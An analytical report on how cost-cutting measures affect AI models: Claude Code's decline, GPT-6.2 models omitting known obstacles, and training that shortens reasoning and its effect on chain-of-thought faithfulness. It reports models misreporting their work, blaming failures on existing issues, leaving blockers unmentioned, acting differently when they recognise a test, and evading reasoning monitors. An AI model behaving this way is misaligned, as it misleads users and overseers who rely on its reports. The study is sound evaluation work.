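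Opus 4.7 writes more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic therefore introduced word limits with Opus 4.7 in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. They limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task required more detail. An agent may use the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what it will do next, so limiting it can affect the work as well as its presentation.

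Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss from the word limits. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. Anthropic published no other figure for the harm from any of the three changes, including the lower effort setting.

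Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. The changes reached different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

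### One developer's session logs

The most detailed outside evidence is an analysis that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed as a complaint on GitHub, a site where developers share code. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the complaint to April 2 and quotes its title, in which she blames "the Feb updates." The logs used in the analysis came from another developer, benvanik (2026), who posted the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude Opus 4.6 itself wrote the analysis from his data.

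The logs cover 6,852 sessions between January 30 and April 1 from four programming projects, including low-level software for graphics chips. They contain 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 | Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
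| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The analysis describes this as a shift from research first to edit first. In early February, the model typically read the file it was going to change, read related files and tests, and searched the rest of the code for other uses of the same function. By March, it often read only the file it was changing, or edited without reading even that file. Sometimes it inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it, a mistake that reading the file would probably have prevented.

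The evidence on early stopping is weaker. benvanik wrote a script that searched the model's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue," and made the model carry on when it found one. The script fired 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and never before that. However, he added each phrase after an incident where the model tried to stop, so the zero count before March 8 is not a fair baseline. The totals are also inconsistent, since the counts add up to 149 by category and 176 by day.

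Only 18 of the categorized cases were premature stopping. In the largest category, with 73 cases, the model used phrases such as "existing issue" to attribute a failure to something other than its own changes. The script counted every such phrase as an excuse because the project's rules held that all tests passed before the model began work. These phrases may usually have been false excuses, but the script would also have counted accurate reports.

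### Hidden reasoning and missing reasoning

The analysis attributes the shift to shorter reasoning. Reasoning length was hard to measure because Claude Code gradually stopped saving readable reasoning in the logs between March 5 and March 12. But each block still had a signature, a coded field whose length correlated with the length of the reasoning at 0.971 across the 7,146 blocks where both were available. benvanik used the signatures to estimate that the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March, and was about 600 after March 12.

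Cherny replied on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that the March change hid the reasoning from users but did not reduce it. He suggested that Claude, when it analyzed the logs, may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a good answer to the part of the analysis that links the hiding to the decline in quality because they happened at the same time. It doesn't explain the February estimates, because the logs still contained all the reasoning then.

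Cherny offered two other explanations. On February 9, Anthropic made adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, the default for Opus 4.6. It then lowered the default effort, a change he dated to March 3. Only the first change came early enough to explain a fall in February.

Other details in the logs also don't fit well with the lower effort setting as the cause. File reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 3.2 in the week of February 23, and to a low of 1.6 in the week of March 30. About two thirds of that fall came before Anthropic changed the default, and the estimated length of the reasoning hardly moved after the change. In the discussion below Cherny's reply, a user named noxa, who identified himself as the report's author, said he had been using maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings worked as intended, neither of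 Cherny's explanations accounts for the March results.

The developer's own way of working also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects, which may have needed different amounts of reading. His requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work, including research. If a subagent read a file and the main agent edited it, the analysis might have counted the edit as made without reading the file.

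The early period also had far fewer edits, about 1,160 compared with about 14,900 between March 8 and March 23. The first figure is implied by the 72 edits to unread files, which made up 6.2% of the total. With so few edits, a few unusual sessions could have shifted the baseline considerably. The model made 21.8 reads per edit in the first few days of the logs, so the ratio varied widely even before the supposed decline.

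The logs are good evidence that this developer's agents read less before editing and that he interrupted them more often, but they can't establish why. They end on April 1, about two weeks before Anthropic added the word limits, and cover only the first week of the caching bug. InfoQ concludes that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, but the logs can't support that for the word limits and are weak evidence of it for effort.

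Other complaints also suggest that effort was only part of the problem. Nolan quotes a research manager at Microsoft who had set effort to the maximum and still found the model sloppy. When another user sent in five sessions, Cherny, posting again as bcherny, found that all of them had run at high effort. The model had invented details on turns where it produced no reasoning, and he suspected adaptive thinking was the cause.

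*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That is far larger than Anthropic's 3%, but it covers the whole decline and can't be divided among the changes. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) raises another possibility, that users had grown used to the model and begun to notice its flaws. This may explain some complaints, but Anthropic has confirmed that real faults caused others.

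### Latency, usage limits and the chip shortage

Anthropic said it lowered the effort because users faced long waits and heavy token use made them reach their limits sooner. Cherny described medium effort as a good point on the "intelligence-latency/cost curve" for most users. Cost was therefore part of the decision, at least in terms of how much users could get from their subscriptions. Using fewer tokens per task also saves Anthropic money on flat subscriptions, but its public statements don't show how much this influenced the decision.

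Many users suspected that Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand and was rationing the model's reasoning. Anthropic told Axios that the change in effort was unrelated to any shortage of computing power or to Mythos, a larger model it was then testing. In its account of the three changes, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models.

Anthropic's computing capacity was under pressure. The company told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and that computing power was a constraint across the industry. It had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at busy times. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* cites a 48% rise in the hourly price of renting AI chips and links changes like Anthropic's to the shortage. An internal memo by OpenAI's revenue chief claimed that Anthropic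 had failed to secure enough computing power, though OpenAI, as a competitor, has an interest in saying so. This evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic was rationing computing power, but it doesn't show that the shortage led to the decision to lower reasoning effort.

The session logs allow a rough check of whether Anthropic cut reasoning when its chips were busy. If it did, the model should have reasoned longer at quiet times, but after March 8 the estimated median was 589 characters per block during working hours on the US West Coast and 485 in the evening and at night. The analysis still concludes that reasoning varied with load, citing large differences between individual hours. The most striking of these, a high median at 1 a.m., comes from only 13 blocks.

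Anthropic's motive for deleting old reasoning is also disputed. The company said the deletion was mainly meant to reduce delays, while a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that it wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions. The two aims are hard to separate because reprocessing a long history takes both time and computing power.

### Did lower effort cause the shortcuts?

To show that lower effort causes a model to make more errors, as hurrying does for a doctor, researchers would need to change only the effort. Anthropic's internal comparison of high and medium effort comes closest to this test. It found slightly worse performance at medium effort, but Anthropic did not publish the tasks or the scores. The change to the public product is much weaker evidence, because the lower default overlapped with the caching bug for almost two weeks and users' tasks were changing throughout.

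A later experiment changed only the effort level. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one mid-tier model at low, medium and high effort, three times each on two tasks. The first task was a piece of code with eight planted bugs, which he graded with 13 hidden tests, and the second was a set of ten mathematics and counting problems. All 18 runs earned full marks. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the code and about a third longer on the problems.

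The extra reasoning did not improve scores on these tasks. But every run got full marks, so the test could not show whether lower effort hurts performance on harder work. Saxton acknowledges this and notes that published benchmarks on long, difficult coding tasks do show gains from higher effort, though the gains shrink at the top effort levels.

The added errors would also have to lean toward an early or obvious answer. The session logs contain hints of this. The model's use of the word "simplest" rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times per 1,000 tool calls, and benvanik describes cases in which it worked around a fault instead of fixing it. But the simplest fix is sometimes the best one, and the analysis does not compare the model's errors with the first solution it considered. A model might edit too soon because it has settled on an answer, or because it has lost track of the files it needs.

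It is also unclear whether users could tell from the model's messages that it had done less work. When the model wrote that it had reached a good stopping point, users could at least see that it was stopping. A skipped file read is less obvious, though anyone who checks the log can find it. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the model directly, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. Nobody systematically compared the model's final messages with its logs to see whether it reported checks it had not made.

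No one measured faithfulness either. After users corrected it, the model sometimes wrote that its work had been "lazy and wrong" or that it had rushed. These remarks may be accurate, but a model can also produce them because the user has just complained, so they are poor evidence of what caused the error. The explanations in the analysis are poor evidence too, since Claude wrote them, and it states at the end that it cannot tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply.

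The caching bug could have affected the model's explanations more directly. If a user asked about an edit after Claude Code had deleted the reasoning behind it, the model could only reconstruct an explanation from the code and the remaining conversation. That explanation might sound convincing but be wrong, even if the deleted reasoning had been faithful.

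## OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 models and unreported obstacles

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday use. Both cost less to run than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and do at least as well on several benchmarks. But OpenAI found that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, such as a missing file, from their reports to the user. Both also write less than their predecessors, so the cost savings may have contributed to these omissions. This is uncertain because both models are newly trained, and the training alone could have changed how they report their work.

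### Where the saving comes from

A task can become cheaper because each token costs less or because the model uses fewer of them. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens and Sol costs $10, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for input and output, and 60% less for cached input, which the provider has already processed.

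The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, found in November 2026 that Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task. The new models' index results in the table come from *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. GPT-6 Astra's prices are calculated from the discounts, and its cost per task from the 15% figure.

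| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | about 57 | about $6.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 62 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 57 | $1.01 |

If Sol used the same number of tokens as GPT-6 Astra, it would cost 10% to 20% as much, depending on how much of the input was cached. The measured 15% falls within that range, so it isn't evidence that Sol reasons less. Lower prices could also account for all of GPT-6.2 Astra's saving of about 40% on the index.

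OpenAI reports a larger saving on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America, the new Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. If OpenAI calculated both costs at list prices, the discounts can't explain all of that. Suppose the whole bill had been for cached input, which had the largest discount. Token use must still have fallen to less than

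(1/3) / 0.4 ≈ 0.83

of its earlier level, a drop of at least 17%. With no cached input, the same calculation gives (1/3) / 0.8 ≈ 0.42, a drop of at least 58%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the models "very token-efficient" in a post quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Altman added that OpenAI had more work to do to make them nice to work with.

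Many early users agreed with that last point. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports complaints about unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models ended too soon. OpenAI believes some reviewers missed last-minute improvements. This is plausible for at least one reviewer, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer. Eight minutes after the launch, according to 极客公园, he advised against using the new model, so he is very unlikely to have based that view on the public version. In any case, scattered complaints can't show whether the new models stop early more often than the old ones. OpenAI's tests are better evidence because they compare models on the same tasks.

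### A report that leaves out the missing file

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes the main findings of the system card, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a new model. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. According to OpenAI's announcement, the omissions became more frequent in two tests.

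OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had already listed a test of that name in October, along with one called Broken Search Tool. Broken Search Tool also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, under the heading "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users." Its name suggests that it involves a search tool that doesn't work, which an honest report would mention.

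Such an omission is a failure of honest reporting rather than of accuracy, as an invented example shows. A shop asks an agent to remove duplicates from its mailing list, take out everyone who has opted out of marketing emails, and report back. The agent can't find the opt-out file. It removes the duplicates correctly and writes: "I removed 214 duplicate entries and saved the cleaned list. It is ready for the November mailing."

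The number is right, and if nobody on the list has opted out, the list is right too. A test that graded only the list would then give the agent full marks. But the shop now believes the agent checked for opt-outs, and it will send the emails without checking for itself. The missing file is not the agent's fault, and being unable to check is not a shortcut, but the agent took one when it called the list ready anyway.

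"Deception" may be too strong a word for this. The agent may have left out the file because it treated the problem as minor, without anything like an intention to mislead, although the shop is misled either way.

An honest message would need one more sentence, such as "I could not find the opt-out file, so I did not remove anyone who has opted out." That is about 20 tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, it costs

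20 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.0008

or less than a tenth of a cent. OpenAI and its customers therefore save almost nothing when a model drops the sentence. If pressure to save tokens does cause such omissions, it probably does so indirectly, by making the model terse about everything.

OpenAI reports that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests that the models often notice obstacles but don't report them, since an instruction to report obstacles would help less if the models had missed them. Developers who use the same models in their own software may get less complete reports unless they write similar instructions.

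The new models also took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, but their reports were less complete. A company that checked only its agents' actions would have missed the decline in reporting.

These results may overstate how well GPT-6.2 Astra behaves. OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If it behaves better when it judges that it is being tested, it may leave more obstacles unreported and take more improper actions in real use than in tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder over time, so he regards similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind.

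OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that look for misconduct in its written reasoning. This is closer to faithfulness, but it is a different measure. The September system card lists monitor evasion under adversarial conditions, separately from its tests under ordinary ones, so the evasion tests probably show what a model can conceal rather than how well its reasoning reflects its answers in everyday work. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of monitoring has little value where it matters, or soon will, although he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

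### An outside count of reasoning tokens

*OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) provides independent evidence that the models reason less. micjm runs Agent Duel, a platform built on the coding agent OpenCode, where two models do the same real task and developers vote between them. For each model, micjm divided the median number of reasoning tokens by the median for its opponents on the same tasks. A model with a median of 3,000 tokens would score one half if its opponents' median was 6,000.

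Developers might have given the new models easier work. The comparison accounts for this because both models in a duel face the same task, so an easy task should shorten the opponent's reasoning too. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned about as much as their opponents. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reasoned much less than theirs and stood out from the other models.

| Drop from the previous version | Sol, p-value | Astra, p-value |
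|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 0.00013 | 0.0064 |
| Output tokens | 0.0055 | 0.022 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a drop at least this large by chance if nothing had changed. When each p-value is multiplied by four, a strict correction for running four tests, only the one for Astra's output tokens is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop in reasoning is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least on this platform.

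One weakness of the method is that the ratio depends on the opponents. A model released in November may have faced different rivals from one released in September, and if the newer rivals reasoned longer, the ratio would fall without any change in OpenAI's models. Developers who use Agent Duel chose the tasks, and their work may not resemble a typical customer's. The duels also run on OpenCode, so they don't show how much the models reason in ChatGPT or Codex.

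micjm calls the two models "underthinking outliers," which goes further than the token counts can. A better model may simply need less reasoning. The index scores fit that more favorable reading, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points above its predecessor. But a high score reveals little about how well a model reports an obstacle.

### Why cost tuning remains an inference

micjm concludes that OpenAI tuned the models to save money. OpenAI certainly wanted them to use fewer tokens, since it advertises the result. It is less clear how it achieved this. It may have used a length penalty in training, lowered the effort at which the models normally run, or produced models that solve problems in fewer steps. The last of these would save money without anyone having traded quality for it.

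The link between shorter reasoning and unreported obstacles is even weaker, because GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra differ in training as well as reasoning length. The comparison for Sol is less direct still, because OpenAI compared Sol's reporting with that of GPT-6 Astra, whose output tokens cost five times as much. Any difference may therefore reflect the kind of model as much as the new version.

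Training could produce the omissions without any pressure to save tokens. In his review of the models in practice, Mowshowitz writes that Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Developers often use such graders to score a model's work during training. If a grader scores a report of success higher when it doesn't mention a missing file, the model will learn not to mention it, however many tokens it has.

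Pressure to be brief is still a plausible cause. A model that has learned to keep its final messages short has to leave something out, and it could easily omit a caveat about one blocked step when the rest of the work went well. Anthropic's word limits in Claude Code that spring created a similar pressure to shorten messages, though nobody reported whether caveats were cut first. The success of the Codex instructions is compatible with either cause, because an instruction to mention obstacles could overcome a habit of being brief or of claiming success.

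To tell whether the cost saving or training causes the omissions, researchers could run one model at several effort levels on tasks with a missing file or a broken tool, and count how often it reports the problem. If omissions became more common as effort fell, the cost saving would be the cause. If the rate didn't change with effort, training would be the likelier cause, including any training that had made the model terse.

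OpenAI reportedly lowered the reasoning setting of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, during an experiment in July 2026. Changing the setting on a single model comes closer to the right comparison than a new release does, but OpenAI would still have to check the model's final messages against its logs at both settings.

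## Training models to reason in fewer tokens

When a company releases a cheaper model, outsiders can't tell how the same model would have behaved without the pressure to save tokens. With an open model, they can train a copy to reason briefly and compare it with the original. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo3-7B-Think, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with three kinds of length pressure. Faithfulness usually fell, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, but disclosure of outside influences mostly persisted.

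### Three ways to reward brevity

All three methods use reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times (16 times in this experiment), and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The methods differ in how the reward depends on length.

ThinkPrune sets a hard cap during training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut off every answer at L tokens before grading it:

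reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain the correct final answer, otherwise 0

A correct answer earns no reward if it exceeds the token cap. Under a cap of 4,000, correct answers of 500 and 3,900 tokens earn the same reward, so the pressure to shorten answers stops once they fit. Hou and colleagues lowered the cap in stages from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens. The average output of a model with 1.5 billion parameters then fell from 10,355 to 3,574 tokens across four mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, halved its output, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%.

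The cap applies only during training, unlike a token limit imposed on a model that was not trained to work within one. On hard competition problems, the small model still averaged 5,631 tokens, far above the last cap. In one example, the tokens it spent on understanding the problem fell from 453 to 166, a saving that need not involve a shortcut.

L1 trains a model to obey a stated length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1000 tokens" to each question and used the reward

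reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − length|

With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85. A correct answer of 500 tokens gets the same reward, because the penalty applies to answers that are too short as well as too long. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens gets 0. The target varied at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens during training so that users could later choose their own. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats the target as a maximum, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the version trained to match the target exactly.

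The third method, group length penalty or GLP, compares the model's answers to the same question with one another. Each correct answer gets a length score:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Suppose the model gives four correct answers of 400, 800, 1,200 and 2,000 tokens. The range is 1,600 tokens, so the 800-token answer scores 0.5 − 400/1,600 = 0.25.

| Length in tokens | Length score |
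|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 |
| 800 | 0.25 |
| 1,200 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −0.5 |

The developer multiplies this score by a chosen weight and adds it to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short, so a 400-token wrong answer would score 0 instead of 0.5.

Unlike ThinkPrune's cap, GLP keeps rewarding shorter answers however short they already are. Four answers of 40, 80, 120 and 200 tokens would get the same scores as those in the table. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes how rewards that combine correctness with length can lead to "length collapse", in which the number of tokens falls sharply while the reward keeps rising. This happens because the model has found a way to earn reward that its developers did not intend.

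Companies use such penalties in commercial models. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model with both versions of the L1 reward. DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a token penalty that is stronger at lower effort settings. A length penalty produced that model's low-effort behavior, so experiments on length penalties are also relevant to effort settings.

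### Similar lengths, different accuracy

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the models on about 2,200 mathematics competition problems. They ran the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Together with ThinkPrune and GLP, this gave five settings for each model and 15 in all. The table shows average reasoning length and accuracy on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test.

| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
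|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,406 tokens, 92% | 5,497 tokens, 89% | 5,050 tokens, 92% |
| ThinkPrune | 1,781 tokens, 91% | 1,061 tokens, 93% | 3,410 tokens, 93% |
| GLP | 855 tokens, 91% | 893 tokens, 90% | 1,467 tokens, 90% |
| L1, target 3,000 | 2,687 tokens, 87% | 2,474 tokens, 87% | 1,422 tokens, 67% |
| L1, target 1,000 | 429 tokens, 70% | 752 tokens, 75% | 1,292 tokens, 71% |
| L1, target 512 | 347 tokens, 68% | 436 tokens, 69% | 1,231 tokens, 68% |

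GLP removed 71% to 84% of the reasoning on mathematics problems and lowered accuracy by at most two points, so most of what these models originally wrote was unnecessary for getting the problems right. Accuracy fell somewhat more on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, where Olmo3-7B dropped from 81% to 77%.

The results for Olmo3-7B also show that length doesn't determine accuracy. The model wrote almost the same number of tokens under GLP as under L1 with a target of 3,000, but got 90% right under GLP and 67% under L1. L1 barely taught it to follow length targets, since it wrote about 1,400 tokens when asked for 3,000 and about 1,200 when asked for 512. L1 training seems to have damaged the model more generally. This matters because Olmo3-7B under L1 also had the largest losses of faithfulness in the experiment.

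### Predicting a model from its reasoning

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposed measuring faithfulness indirectly, by testing whether reading a model's reasoning helps someone predict its answers in similar cases. It should help if the reasoning reflects what determines the model's answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues adopted this measure.

Another model acts as the observer. It sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question. In one condition it also sees the written reasoning for the original answer. The measure is

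faithfulness = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

where a_cot is the observer's accuracy with the reasoning and a_no its accuracy without. If the reasoning raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, faithfulness is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The observer made 30 errors per 100 predictions without the reasoning, and the reasoning removed 10 of them. Dividing by the errors that remained matters because an observer who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve.

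The questions come from seven datasets. Most ask for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will leave. The similar question describes another real case from the same dataset. In Mayne and colleagues' version, the two cases differ in at most two features.

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and got scores between 11% and 37%. To test whether any sensible commentary on a case would help the observer, they replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Scores were 1.7 to 4.3 points higher with the model's own explanations, so these contain some information about that particular model, but another model's explanations provide much of the same benefit.

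Because the measure is an average, a good score can hide misleading explanations. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose which of two equal groups an autonomous car should hit. It let the car continue toward four men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to make the car swerve.

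A model that gives different answers to the same question also limits how well anyone can predict it. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time. Even an observer who knows every usual answer will be right only 90% of the time. If the observer's accuracy without the reasoning is 0.70, the highest possible faithfulness is

(0.90 − 0.70) / 0.30 ≈ 67%

If consistency drops to 80%, the ceiling drops to 33%. Reasoning that gives the observer half of the possible improvement would then score 17%, compared with 33% for the more consistent model, even though it is no worse at conveying what can be predicted.

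### Why faithfulness fell

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found significantly lower faithfulness in 11 of the 15 settings. The table gives faithfulness, with consistency in brackets. Consistency is how often 10 repeated answers matched the model's most common one.

| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.8% (90.9%) | 32.7% (89.1%) | 38.4% (91.9%) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% (91.3%) | 29.0% (87.9%) | 38.5% (91.5%) |
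| GLP | 33.1% (90.9%) | 23.0% (84.9%) | 29.7% (88.8%) |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3% (87.8%) | 26.4% (86.2%) | 20.3% (83.2%) |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4% (89.3%) | 24.3% (87.1%) | 21.3% (84.4%) |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6% (89.4%) | 24.6% (88.0%) | 21.5% (84.7%) |

The count of 11 overstates how general the pattern is, because nine of the 15 settings come from three L1 models run with different targets. Of the nine models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained, six were less faithful in at least one setting. The other three stayed faithful even though their reasoning became substantially shorter. On the prediction tasks, ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29%. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's by 65% and slightly raised its faithfulness.

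Changes in faithfulness closely followed changes in consistency (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but only loosely followed changes in length (0.46). Before GLP training, Qwen3-4B scored 32.7% for faithfulness, which was 51% of its ceiling of 64.0%. After training, the ceiling was 49.2%. The model would have scored 25.1% if it had still reached 51% of the ceiling, and it actually scored 23.0%. The lower ceiling, which reflects the model's inconsistency, therefore accounts for about 80% of the loss. By the same calculation, inconsistency accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings.

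It attributes only about a quarter to inconsistency for Qwen3-4B under L1 with the two shorter targets, where the reasoning itself had become a poorer guide.

The diabetes dataset illustrates how inconsistency affects an explanation. It contains medical records of women from the Pima, a Native American people with high rates of diabetes. The original Olmo3-7B based its answers almost entirely on glucose. It answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. An observer who read that reasoning could easily predict the model's answer for the next patient. Consistency was 99.4% and faithfulness was 76.7%.

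After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. An observer who used that reasoning to predict the answer for another prediabetic patient would be right little more than half the time. Consistency fell to 83.5% and faithfulness to 11.8%.

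Whether this counts as a loss of faithfulness is debatable. The model may have relied on glucose each time it said so, but weighed a borderline value differently by chance. Even so, someone reading the reasoning to learn how the model makes decisions would infer a rule that the model no longer follows. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) provides some independent support for linking the two properties. It compared the earlier steps that a model's next step or answer depends on with the steps that the text presents as support for it. The mismatch tended to be larger for answers the model was less certain about, but it was only weakly linked to wrong answers.

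The reasoning also became less informative about cases where a small change in the patient changes the answer, so inconsistency is only part of the explanation. The original models were already poor at this. Olmo3-7B answered no for an obese woman in her thirties with prediabetic glucose and low genetic risk, and yes for an otherwise identical woman with medium genetic risk. Its reasoning about the first woman mentioned genetic risk but set it aside and based the answer on glucose. All three observers that read this reasoning wrongly predicted no for the second woman, while all three that had not read it correctly predicted yes. In such cases, the original models' reasoning lowered the observers' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After training, it lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

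Shorter reasoning may not have caused the inconsistency. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, but not with copies trained on the same mathematics problems without length pressure. Training on mathematics could itself have made the models' judgments about patients and employees less consistent. The L1 results suggest this, since all three models were least consistent with the longest target and most consistent with the shortest. The differences are only one or two points, but they should run in the opposite direction if shorter reasoning were causing the inconsistency.

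The effect also varied with the task. On a dataset about whether bank customers would accept an offer, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its faithfulness by about 20 points. A company that shortens a model's reasoning would need to measure consistency on its own task, which it can do by repeating questions, without a theory of faithfulness.

### Which influences the reasoning still reveals

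Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested disclosure by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the cue changed the model's answer. A separate model, the monitor, then read only the written reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the monitor catches more of the influenced answers and raises fewer false alarms.

Suppose a model picks option D in 20% of attempts without the cue and in 60% with it. The cue then accounts for at least 40 of every 60 choices of D, or two thirds. If the monitor flags half of the D answers, that is 0.5 / 0.667, or 75%, of the number it should flag. If it also flags nothing in 90% of the cases where there is no influence, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

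Lewis-Lim and colleagues took one set of cues, about the user's views, from FACE-Eval, a test that Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. For example, a user might ask whether tax credits for clean energy are sound policy, while a profile or browsing history reveals the user's politics. Gema and colleagues found that models disclose tailoring their answer more often when the cue is an explicit summary of the user's preference than when they must infer the preference from raw material. Models also disclose it more often when the cue is in the user's message than when it is in a tool's output.

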